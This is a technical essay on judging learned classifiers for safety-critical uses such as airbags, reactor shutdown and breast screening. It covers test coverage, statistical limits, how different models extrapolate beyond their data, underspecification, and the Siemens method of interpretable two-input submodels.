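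| Inputs | Cells at ten intervals each | Largest share that 40,000 points can touch | Share of each range needed to enclose 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% | 22% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.0004% | 63% |
| 30 | 10^30 | 4 in 10^26 | 86% |

As the table shows, submodels with two or three inputs are appealing largely because data can fill their cells, at least in principle. For the full problem, the cell count again overstates the difficulty. Suppose the signals in a crash depended only on the car's speed, the angle of impact and the stiffness of the obstacle. Dividing each into ten steps would give 1,000 kinds of crash, and 40 series would cover at most 4% of them. A manufacturer could perhaps simulate the rest. But nobody knows for certain how few underlying quantities are enough, and a faulty sensor can produce combinations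 of signals that no crash would.

A classifier can have a low failure rate even when test coverage is poor, because it may be right in most of the cells without test inputs, and the system may rarely enter the cells where it is wrong. A learned model's behavior in these untested cells has to be examined separately.

### An average over the tested inputs

Even an excellent test result is an average over the inputs the testers used, so it gives no assurance about any particular input. Suppose the reactor's classifier is right on 3 million independently sampled readings, which puts the limit on its error rate at one in a million. Suppose it also always wrongly keeps the reactor running when a cold vessel has high pressure, and one in 10 million readings is of this kind. The test has a 74% chance of including none of them.

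Now the plant adopts a new start-up procedure, after which cold vessels with high pressure make up 1% of the readings. The classifier's error rate rises to at least 1%, 10,000 times the limit, although nobody has changed the classifier. The test result was correct, but it applied only to the old mixture of inputs.

Dietterich (2025) explains in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* that machine learning theory provides statistical guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the inputs in use come mostly from a region that the training data cover poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Conformal prediction, a method that attaches error guarantees to a model's outputs, has a similar restriction in its basic form. Ordinary software has the problem too. Littlewood and Strigini mention that the reliability of the same operating system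 differs greatly from one site to another.

Dietterich proposes deliberately collecting examples from every scenario in which the system is meant to work, instead of relying on whatever data happen to be available. This makes the statistics more robust. Suppose engineers divide the reactor's operation into ten scenarios, including cold starts, and the classifier passes about 530 random tests in each. With 95% confidence, its error rate is then below 1% in all ten scenarios at once, even if the plant later spends more time in one of them. But this limit applies only to the average error rate within each scenario, doesn't cover scenarios nobody thought of, and is far above 10^-9.

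### Can outcomes justify a model that nobody has inspected?

The calculations so far support the Siemens group, but they mainly concern very rare failures, and many decisions don't need failure rates that low. If the acceptable risk is not too low, a large enough study can measure the risk directly, without anyone knowing the model's decision at every input.

The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, tested artificial intelligence in breast screening by randomly assigning more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software rated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Usually one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

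Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next appointment. In *The Lancet* in 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with the software and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This difference could be due to chance, so the trial showed only that the new procedure was not appreciably worse. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers with the software and 73.8% without it, and both procedures correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. An earlier analysis had found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

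There are far too many possible mammograms to inspect, and nobody has determined what the software would do with each of them. The trial avoided this problem by measuring what happened to the patients. Because it tested the software together with the radiologists, it also measured whether the gains from the software made up for the lost second readings, which no study of the classifier alone could have done.

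The trial compared averages, so it can't rule out that the software does worse for some small group of women. A hospital that uses different scanners or a later version of the software would also need some reason to think the results still apply.

Waymo's driverless taxis are an example from outside medicine. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the taxis with human drivers in the same cities. The taxis had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The comparison is not randomised, and the result depends on how well the human benchmark matches the taxis' roads and hours.

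These results fit Kalra and Paddock's calculations quite well. A distance of 56.7 million miles is enough to reveal a large reduction in injuries, but it is too short to reveal much about deaths, since human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause only about 0.6 deaths over that distance. Waymo also had to put driverless cars on public roads before it could know how they compared with human drivers, so its record could not have justified the first driverless trips.

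### London and Rudin on tested reliability and explanation

The philosopher Alex London defends reliance on outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and that researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good grounds for using these drugs because they had seen them work. Some treatments backed by a convincing theory turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that when causes are not fully understood, regulators should care more about whether a system is accurate and reliable at a specified task than about whether anyone can explain its decisions.

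In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for nearly the opposite policy in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She holds that for structured data with meaningful inputs, simple, understandable models are often about as accurate as complex ones. If so, people who choose a black box give up the chance to find its errors and gain little accuracy. One of her examples is an X-ray classifier that relied on the word "portable" in the image, a sign of the type of equipment, rather than on the patient's condition. It could still score well in a test at the same hospital, because the type of equipment correlates with how ill the patients are.

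Someone could accept both arguments, because London's is about what evidence is enough to use a system and Rudin's is about which system to build. They could build an interpretable model wherever it performs as well as an opaque one, and still insist on a trial before using it. London and Rudin disagree about how often people must give up accuracy to get a model they can understand, and how much they gain from understanding it. London's examples of plausible but harmful treatments suggest that experts who inspect a model may approve of a decision boundary only because it agrees with a mistaken theory.

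Rudin's case seems stronger for the airbag. The inputs are 30 measured or derived quantities, and the Siemens group separated its 40 series with four submodels of two inputs each, so a complex model could not have been more accurate on those data. The manufacturer also could not run anything like the aspirin trials before the first sale. London's case seems stronger for mammograms, because the inputs are pixels, no one can write down what each should contribute, and a trial is possible. Neither Rudin nor London asks for a model whose decision is known at every input.

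### When statistics are enough

Statistics alone can justify relying on a classifier if people use it often enough to gather evidence, can observe the outcomes, keep conditions stable, and can tolerate the errors that occur in the meantime. How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the required error rate.

To show that a classifier's error rate is below some limit p₀, a team needs about 3/p₀ uses without error. A classifier whose true rate is exactly p₀ makes three errors on average in that many uses, however small p₀ is. A stricter limit therefore makes the test longer, but it doesn't make testing an unsuitable system any safer. Three errors are easily tolerable if each means an unnecessary second scan, but no one would run the test with passengers on board if each meant the loss of an airliner.

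Breast screening meets the conditions fairly well. Tens of thousands of women take part each year in a single region, and missed cancers usually come to light within a few years. The existing procedure misses about a quarter of cancers, so a new one need not be nearly perfect before it is tried. Driverless taxis meet the conditions less fully, because a serious error may kill someone and developers keep changing the software. Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, which means accepting limited risks to learn about larger ones. Littlewood and Strigini think that society should then decide openly whether the risk is acceptable, instead of overstating the technical evidence.

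An emergency shutdown system rarely has to act, so its test record grows slowly. If each of 100 identical plants needs it once a year, the operators will need 30 years to record the 3,000 successful shutdowns that would support a failure probability of one in 1,000. By then they will probably have replaced some of the equipment.

Long records can also mislead when a design changes. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) equates this to taking one flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. This record is very strong evidence about the aircraft, crews and procedures that produced it, but much weaker evidence about a new learned component that an airline installs in the same aircraft.

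Airbag makers can learn a great deal from crashes on the road because so many airbags are in use, but too late to help the people hurt in those crashes. Before the first sale, the makers have a few dozen crash series and whatever they can simulate, so much of their confidence has to come from what they know about the classifier.

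## What does a learned classifier do where it has no data?

Where a learned classifier has no data, its decisions depend on how its formula happens to extend into that region. Engineers can work this out on paper for some kinds of model, but others require a great deal of computing.

### Why the support vector machine's decision flips

The Siemens group's paper in Mikut and Reischl contains a picture of two classes of points in a plane and a support vector machine that separates them acceptably. In a part of the plane with no points, the decision changes for no visible reason. The group calls this change arbitrary, which is fair from the viewpoint of someone who sees only the data. But it isn't random, because it follows from the classifier's formula:

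f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

Here x is the new input, the x_i are the training examples, and y_i is +1 for an example of class 1 and −1 for an example of class 0. The training algorithm chooses the weights α_i, which are never negative, and the constant b. The classifier picks class 1 if f(x) is positive and class 0 if it is negative. K is the kernel, a measure of how similar two inputs are. In their 2008 example, Nusser and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel:

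K(x_i, x) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x‖²)

This is 1 when x equals the example and falls towards 0 as x moves away, faster if γ is large. Each example therefore shifts the score towards its own class, but only nearby. Far from all the examples, the sum approaches 0 and f(x) approaches b. If b is positive, the classifier picks class 1 far out in every direction, even where all the nearest examples belong to class 0.

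One input is enough to show this. Suppose there is a class 1 example at x = 1 and a class 0 example at x = −1, both weights and γ are 1, and b is 0.1:

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²) + 0.1

| x | f(x) | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.88 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.27 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.08 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.10 | 1 |

As x decreases, the decision changes from class 1 to class 0 just below zero, as expected. At about x = −2.52 it changes back to class 1, although the only example on that side belongs to class 0. With b = −0.1, the second change is on the positive side instead, and the classifier picks class 0 above 2.52.

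These coefficients are illustrative. An algorithm that learned from these two examples alone would set b to 0 by symmetry, and in exact arithmetic the decision would then never flip back. On an ordinary computer, though, both exponentials round to zero below about x = −28, so the class depends on how the programmer handled a score of exactly zero.

The same formula tells an engineer how far out the decision settles. If r is the distance to the nearest example, f(x) differs from b by at most Σα_i · exp(−γr²). So f(x) must have the same sign as b once

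r > √(ln(Σα_i / |b|) / γ)

In the example this distance is √(ln 20), or about 1.73. The group's cautionary example therefore follows one of the simplest rules of any model when the input is far enough away. The difficult region is closer to the training examples, where the influences of many of them overlap and the boundary can form loops and islands.

A simple rule can still be dangerous. Suppose a support vector machine is trained on the reactor's records, and its constant term b happens to have the sign that means "keep running". The machine shuts the reactor down at 220 °C and 12 bar, among the recorded upsets. With a narrow enough kernel, it keeps the reactor running at 300 °C and 20 bar, where both sensors are at their limits. Any engineer would reject that decision, but the records contain no example that shows it is wrong.

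The submodels that Nusser and colleagues propose as a remedy also use Gaussian kernels, so their decision far from the data is also the sign of b. Experts who inspect a picture of a submodel will see this only if the picture covers the full range of both sensors, not just the part that contains data.

### How other models continue

A linear model computes f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per input. Its boundary is flat, so the class changes at most once along any straight line. For example, a rule that shuts the reactor down when T/10 + P exceeds 27, with T in °C and P in bar, classifies every record correctly. But in a cold vessel at 0 °C and 20 bar, the sum is only 20, so the rule keeps the reactor running above the vessel's design limit of 18 bar. The flat boundary does not prevent this error, but anyone can easily find it from the formula.

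A decision tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as "is the temperature above 190 °C?", and assigns one class to each resulting box. Rules A and B are trees with a single test. The usual algorithms place every threshold between two values that occur in the data, so moving an input beyond its largest or smallest recorded value doesn't change the class. The tree therefore gives 300 °C and 20 bar the same class as 230 °C and 13 bar. A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, behaves the same way. This seems reasonable for an overheated reactor, but for the cold vessel at 40 °C and 15 bar, the tree returns its answer for 100 °C and 13 bar, and there are no records near that point either.

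Lookup tables with clamped edges work similarly. A table stores an output for each point on a grid, the controller interpolates between grid points, and any reading beyond the edge gets the value at the edge. The advantage over a tree is that an engineer can read every entry and fill in by hand those that have no data. This becomes impossible with many inputs, because the number of entries grows as fast as the number of cells in the coverage calculation.

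A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the class of the closest recorded example, so its decision depends on how the designers measure distance. Suppose both patches of reactor data have examples at their corners. With temperature in °C and pressure in bar, the closest example to the cold vessel is the one at 100 °C and 8 bar, and the classifier keeps the reactor running. If the designers record pressure in kilopascals instead, pressure differences become 100 times larger. The closest example is then the upset at 200 °C and 13 bar, and the classifier shuts the reactor down. In practice designers rescale the inputs first, but they still have to decide how many degrees count as much as one bar.

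Gaussian processes make the default explicit. The designers start with a prior, an assumption about the output before any data arrive, and the predicted mean is

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹(y − m)

where m is the prior mean, y the recorded outputs, k(x) the kernel values between x and each example, K the kernel values between the examples, and σ² the noise in the records. With a Gaussian kernel k(x) vanishes far from the data, so the mean returns to m and the stated uncertainty returns to its prior level. For a classifier with m = 0, that means a probability of 50% for each class. Mathematically this closely resembles the support vector machine's return to b. The difference is that b is a by-product of fitting the boundary, whereas the designers choose m and can set it to favour shutting down.

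Polynomials are the least suitable for extrapolation, because their highest power soon dominates and the output can become enormous. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) reports this for models of mechanical and similar systems, and finds that neural networks also behave unpredictably outside the training range. It therefore uses the network only inside that range and attaches straight lines at the edges. This makes the extrapolation well-defined in the Siemens group's sense, but whether a straight line is accurate depends on the physical system.

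### Neural networks far from the data

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network's outputs are linear in its input. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and one linear formula applies in each. A straight line from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on the outputs change linearly.

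A ReLU network usually becomes more confident as its input moves far away from the training data. The network computes a score f_k for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(f_k)/Σ exp(f_j). Far enough from the origin in any fixed direction, the scores change linearly with distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others generally keeps growing. If there are two classes and the gap is 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at distance 2, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the confidence tends to 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical weights in any linear region of the network.

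To test how far an input must be from the training data before a network becomes 99.9% confident, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on photographs of ten kinds of object. The enlarged inputs are no longer valid images, because their pixel values exceed the allowed range. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to inputs with a limited range, such as valid images or readings from a sensor that cannot read above 300 °C. But when Hein and colleagues forced the enlarged noise back into range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98% of it.

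A classifier can be wrongly confident even on inputs that have not been scaled up. The network trained on photographs had an average confidence of 95% on new photographs from its ten classes, 80% on pictures of house numbers and 83% on noise. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to give all ten classes equal probability on noise. Its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its test errors did not increase. But its confidence on photographs of classrooms was still about 74%, as it had been without this training. The training had mainly changed the network's behaviour on inputs like the noise it was trained on.

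They also proved that a network built from Gaussian kernels, with no constant b, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. For a system that must decline to decide on unfamiliar inputs, this is better than 99.9% confidence in one class. If the system must choose a class anyway, its choice will depend on tiny differences between the scores.

A ReLU network's output can become linear just outside the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained ReLU networks to predict numbers and fitted straight lines to their outputs just outside the training range. The lines explained over 99% of the variation in every case. They also proved that, for very wide two-layer networks, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with an error inversely proportional to the distance.

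Linear continuation is correct if the true relationship is also linear and the network has learned the right slopes. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network learns them, given enough examples, if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they restricted the data to some directions, the errors were much larger. They compare this to a photo collection that shows camels only in deserts and so lacks certain combinations of features. The reactor's records have a similar gap, because they include high pressure only together with high temperature.

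More data from the same range would not correct a network's outputs outside that range. In *Exactness at Inference* (2026), small ReLU networks learned the function x² from points between −3 and 3. With more points, the error inside this range fell almost tenfold because the networks' linear pieces were better placed, but the outermost pieces still extended indefinitely as straight lines. A network that continued from x = 3 with the slope of x² at that point would output 51 at x = 10, where the correct value is 100.

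### Known is still not correct

The table summarises the rules. "Far" means beyond the range of the data, and the third column assumes that training is complete.

| Model | Decision far from the data | Known in advance? | Correct if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | One class on each side of a flat boundary | Yes, from the weights | The true boundary is flat and the weights are right |
| Tree or forest | Same as at the edge of the data | Yes, though a forest needs a computer | Nothing changes beyond the edge |
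| Clamped lookup table | Same as at the edge of the table | Yes, by reading the entries | The edge entries are right and nothing changes beyond them |
| Nearest neighbour | Class of the closest example | Yes, once the scales are fixed | The chosen distance reflects real similarity |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | The sign of b | Yes, beyond a calculable distance | That class is a suitable default |
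| Gaussian process, Gaussian kernel | Return to the prior | Yes | The designers chose a suitable prior |
| ReLU network | Scores become linear in each direction | Only after analysis, direction by direction | The linear scores rank the classes correctly |

None of the conditions in the last column can be checked with the training data. Each is an assumption about the reactor, the crash or the patient, and has to come from physics or experience. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that for any finite range of data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes within that range and differ arbitrarily outside it.

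A polynomial with five terms, up to x⁹, matches the sine function to within 0.01 between −π and π. At 2π, the sine is zero but the polynomial is about 12. Models with practically the same training loss can follow either the periodic or the polynomial continuation, so the loss cannot show which is right. Someone who knows that the signal comes from a rotating shaft has a good reason to choose the periodic one.

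Extrapolation can still succeed. *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that trained networks often generalise much further beyond their data than existing theoretical guarantees imply, and asks what assumptions about the target function make this possible. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) is more pessimistic about current networks after testing them on physical laws, and suggests combining them with symbolic formulas. Both approaches rely on knowing something about the target function, so their use in a safety-related system depends on whether the engineers can state and defend that knowledge.

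### What counts as "between the data"?

A classifier that only interpolates is not necessarily safe. People can usually see whether a point lies between the examples when there are two input variables, but with 30 they need a definition. A common one uses the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the examples. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A classifier interpolates at inputs inside the hull and extrapolates at inputs outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this definition and reports surprise at finding no existing one in the machine learning literature.

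On this definition, interpolation almost never happens when there are many input variables. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. When d is large, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull of N earlier points if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly outside if N is smaller. As a rough guide, the threshold is about 1,100 points for 30 input variables and 11 trillion for 100.

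Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues passed over a million photographs through a trained network and kept only some of the 512 features it computed. With ten features, 90% of the test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs. With 20 features, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did. They conclude that current models nearly always extrapolate, and that extrapolation can't be a sign of poor performance because these models perform so well.

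Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. If examples lie along a bent wire, a new point on the wire between two of them is between them in the ordinary sense, but it is off the straight line that joins them and so may fall outside the hull. Image data may be like this, with many pixels but few underlying quantities. He compressed the internal features of image classifiers and found that four to eight numbers kept nearly the same accuracy. In this compressed space, most test images were inside the hull.

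Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They showed that data described by a single underlying quantity can still fall outside the hull if the data lie on a curve that bends through many dimensions. The two sides therefore largely agree on the facts but disagree about which space the hull should be drawn in.

For safety, whether an input is inside the hull may be the wrong thing to check. When each image was compressed to 16 numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, but Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than being inside or outside. The reactor example makes this plausible. A reading of 150 °C and 10 bar is inside the hull even though the closest records at that temperature are 2 bar lower, while a reading of 99 °C and 5 bar is outside but may be only one degree from a record.

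Distance from the training data is also an imperfect guide. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports that accuracy fell unevenly as inputs moved away from the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed versions of 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Distance also depends on the choice of units, as in the nearest-neighbour example. A distance measured inside the network can be small even when an input differs from the training data in ways that the network's internal values don't reflect.

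Some engineers trust a model only inside the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) warns that this may be too cautious with many inputs, and describes an enlarged hull that other researchers have proposed. The choice of definition matters little to the Siemens argument, because the gap between the reactor's two patches of data lies inside the hull, and Rules A and B disagree there as well. Since classing an input as interpolation doesn't guarantee the decision, a requirement for well-defined behaviour has to cover both interpolation and extrapolation, as the group's does.

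### Equal test scores, different decisions elsewhere

Rules A and B classify every record correctly but give different results for the cold vessel. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns then depends on something arbitrary, often the random seed, the number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the examples.

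One example is a simple epidemic model with two unknowns: β, the number of people an infected person infects per day at the start, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and we can estimate only this difference from the case counts. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both a disease with β = 1.2 and D = 1 and one with β = 0.25 and D = 20. At the peak, about 1.5% of the population is infected with the first disease, compared with about 48% for the second. More early case counts would not show which disease it is, but a medical study of how long patients remain infectious would.

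D'Amour and colleagues then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and tested them on ordinary and altered photographs.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Strongly reduced contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
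| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The spread in scores on pixelated images is more than 20 times the spread on ordinary ones, and a classifier's score on ordinary images barely helps to predict its rank on pixelated ones. The average matters more here, though, because all 50 classifiers did badly on pixelated images, and even the best of them would have served a user poorly.

These classifiers had nearly identical scores, but pairs of them disagreed on an average of 16% of the ordinary images. On a separate set of photographs that showed familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed on 51%. A maker who has carefully studied one classifier would therefore know rather little about how another classifies a particular image.

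The same thing happened when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers to detect an eye disease caused by diabetes and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The classifiers' performance varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test. Two of them gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed markedly on the new one. The test set for the new camera had only 287 images, but chance would not easily explain the increase in variation.

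The team found the same problem in simple models. It built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic markers. The models performed about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on other participants, and the correlation between a model's performance on the two groups was only 0.135. An expert could read every weight in such a model and still not know which of two markers affects the eye.

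Newer and larger models show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a language model to transcribe speech, using six different seeds. The share of wrong words differed between the six versions by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings similar to the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on recordings from a different source. For a model with a component four times as large, trained with three seeds, the differences were 0.06 points on the similar recordings and 2.66 points on the others. The larger model varied less on the unfamiliar recordings, but three seeds are too few to attribute this to size.

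*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that medical imaging researchers need stronger evidence before they claim that one model is better than another if the seed alone can produce a significant difference between two versions of the same model. Safety evidence likewise applies only to the classifier that the makers tested. If they retrain it, even on the same data, the new classifier may decide differently in regions where it has no data.

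*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) shows that training many versions of a classifier and keeping the one that does best on an extra test is unreliable. The paper measures how often a proof can establish that small changes to an input leave its class unchanged. For handwritten digits, the versions that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%, so the version that did best on one test set may have done so by chance.

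Underspecification also lets the makers add requirements without lowering the test score, because they can choose among many classifiers that score equally well. D'Amour and colleagues found signs that such requirements need not reduce ordinary performance. In the reactor example, requiring a shutdown above 10 bar rules out Rule A and requiring one above 200 °C rules out Rule B, which leaves Rule C with an equally perfect score on the records.

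## How can a classifier be built so that experts can inspect all its decisions?

When several classifiers are equally accurate, developers can choose one that people can understand. The Siemens group builds such a classifier from submodels that each have two or three inputs. Plots of these submodels show an expert the decision at every point, including points where there is no data.

### The algorithm

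The 2007 paper in Mikut and Reischl sets out the procedure for two classes. The designers first choose the preferred class. For an airbag this is "do not fire", because a wrong "fire" is irrevocable. Lugner (2025), whose doctoral thesis deals with restraint systems that act on a predicted collision, also gives the absolute avoidance of false activations a crucial role. The algorithm then goes through these steps:

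1. For every pair of inputs, ignore the other inputs and train a submodel on that pair alone.
2. Among the submodels that misclassify no example of the preferred class, keep the one that misses the fewest examples of the other class.
3. Remove the examples that this submodel assigned to the other class. The remaining training data consist of all the preferred-class examples and the missed ones.
4. Repeat from step 1 until no missed examples remain or no further submodel helps.
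5. To classify a new input, run every submodel on it. If at least one of them picks the other class, so does the whole classifier. Otherwise it picks the preferred class.

If 0 stands for the preferred class and 1 for the other, the last step is a logical OR:

f(x) = g₁(x) ∨ g₂(x) ∨ … ∨ g_k(x)

where each submodel g_j reads only its own two inputs. With 30 inputs, the computer has 435 pairs to try in each round, or 4,060 triples if submodels may use three inputs. The experts only have to look at the few submodels that it keeps.

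### Four clusters in three dimensions

Nusser and colleagues demonstrated the algorithm on CUBES, an artificial data set with three inputs. They scattered 100 examples of class 0, the preferred class, around (0, 0, 0) and 50 examples of class 1 around each of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The first submodel uses inputs 1 and 2. It makes no mistakes in class 0 but misses 53 of the 150 class 1 examples, mostly because the cluster around (0, 0, 1) appears at (0, 0) without the third input and overlaps class 0. The submodel can't detect that cluster without misclassifying class 0 examples. The second submodel uses inputs 2 and 3, where the same cluster appears at (0, 1), well away from class 0. It correctly classifies 49 of the 53 missed examples, which leaves the four errors mentioned earlier.

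To enforce the rule about class 0, the group weighted errors in class 0 ten times as heavily as errors in class 1 during training. When they reduced the factor to four, the classifier missed only one class 1 example, but they warn that this makes it more likely to misclassify new class 0 examples. They also tried a decision tree with a two-input submodel at each node, which ignores this weighting. It classified all of class 1 correctly and misclassified three class 0 examples. That is one error fewer in total, but all three errors are of the more serious kind if class 0 means "do not fire".

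The method can fail completely if the designers prefer the other class. In every two-input plot of CUBES, one cluster of class 1 lies on top of class 0, so a submodel that must spare all of class 1 can hardly assign anything to class 0. In their 2008 paper, Nusser and colleagues get around this by constructing extra inputs. They train a small neural network in which each hidden unit is connected to only two of the original inputs, and use the output of a unit as a new input:

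x_new = tanh(w_i x_i + w_j x_j + b)

With a new input built from inputs 2 and 3, a single submodel misclassifies only four examples of class 0 and none of class 1. The experts need two plots to understand it, one of the submodel and one of the constructed input. That still seems manageable, but each additional constructed input makes the link between the plots and the original sensors less direct.

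### Forty crash tests

For the airbag, the group used expert knowledge to divide the crashes that require firing into two types, which produce different signals. They then ran the algorithm separately for each type and obtained two submodels each time. These are the four submodels that, when combined by OR, decide all 40 series correctly, and they use only six of the 30 inputs. According to the 2007 paper, their boundaries are smooth and agree with what experts know about crashes.

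The tree version needed ten submodels and 13 inputs. It never fired needlessly either, but it missed some crashes, all of the second type. According to the group, crashes of the first type are easier to separate, so an algorithm that always takes the best next split concentrates on them. The comparison gives the OR version an advantage, because only that version was built using knowledge of the two types.

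The tree is also harder to inspect. Its final decision averages the votes of all the nodes that an input passes through, so later nodes can outweigh an earlier one. An expert who sees a bad region in one plot has to trace how the rest of the tree affects the decision there.

The 2007 paper reports no test on new crashes, apart from a remark that the application "is tested successfully". In 2008 Nusser and colleagues wrote that the approach had been deployed in automotive safety electronics, but they referred to the 2007 paper for details. A deployed airbag system presumably went through further tests, but the published argument doesn't include the results.

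This matters because some of the submodels are based on very little evidence. Going by the series numbers printed in the plots, 15 series belong to the first type and six to the second. The first submodel for each type handles all but two of that type's series, so the second seems to exist to catch two crashes.

With so many inputs to choose from, the algorithm could have separated two crashes from the rest by luck. If the inputs were pure noise, the chance that a given input is higher in those two crashes than in all 19 series without firing would be 1 in 210, and the chance that it is lower in both would be the same. Thirty independent inputs would provide 60 such opportunities, so the probability of at least one lucky separation would be about 25%. Pairs of inputs and curved boundaries would provide many more opportunities. Real crash signals are not noise, and an expert who recognises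 a boundary as physically sensible has good grounds for ruling out luck. But this makes the case against luck depend largely on the experts' approval, and the paper doesn't report how many experts looked at the plots or whether they ever rejected one.

### What the plots can prove

Each point in a two-input plot stands for every possible combination of values of the other inputs, and the airbag case has 28 other inputs. The conclusions an expert can draw from the plot depend on the kind of error.

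The airbag fires if any submodel fires, so experts can check for unwanted firing one plot at a time. For each plot, they decide whether firing would be right everywhere in the firing region, regardless of the other 28 inputs. If they correctly answer yes for all four plots, the classifier never fires needlessly in any of the 10^30 cells of the input space. This condition is demanding, because if firing at some point in a plot is right only when a third signal is also high, experts cannot tell from that plot whether the airbag should fire.

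Missed firing is harder to check, because the airbag stays closed only if no submodel triggers it. A region without firing in one plot may be harmless, since another submodel may cover it. Experts need to know whether any dangerous crash falls outside the firing regions in every plot.

Suppose the reactor gets a third sensor, for coolant flow. One submodel shuts the reactor down above 200 °C or above 10 bar. Another shuts it down above 160 °C if the flow is below 20 litres per minute. At 150 °C, 9.5 bar and 5 litres per minute, neither submodel shuts it down. An engineer inspecting the first submodel's plot might accept 150 °C and 9.5 bar, assuming normal cooling, and then accept 150 °C and 5 litres per minute in the second's plot, assuming low pressure. The combination could well be dangerous, but neither plot shows all three values together.

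The airbag's four submodels use six inputs, which have only a million combinations at ten steps per input, so a program could list every combination in which no submodel fires. However, nobody can draw the resulting region in six dimensions, and experts would need another way to judge which combinations are dangerous. The remaining 24 inputs could also show that a crash is severe when the six that the classifier uses do not.

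Designers might try to make the worst error the one that experts can rule out by inspecting the plots. For the reactor, they could prefer "shut down", so that experts could check for a wrong "keep running" one plot at a time. But each submodel's decision to keep the reactor running would then have to be right whatever all the other sensors report. Engineers could hardly approve a "keep running" region in a plant where any one of several readings can signal danger. The OR rule suits problems in which a few signals are enough to justify the irrevocable action.

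Some problems don't have this form. Suppose that three signals, each scaled from 0 to 1, are independent and evenly spread, and that firing is right exactly when their sum exceeds 1.5. To avoid unwanted firing, a submodel that reads only the first two signals must fire only when those two add up to more than 1.5, because the third might be zero. The best OR of two-input submodels without unwanted firing catches 56% of the cases that require firing. It misses, for example, three signals at 0.7 each. Yet the correct rule is a sum that is easy to understand, so a classifier can be readable without restricting the number of inputs.

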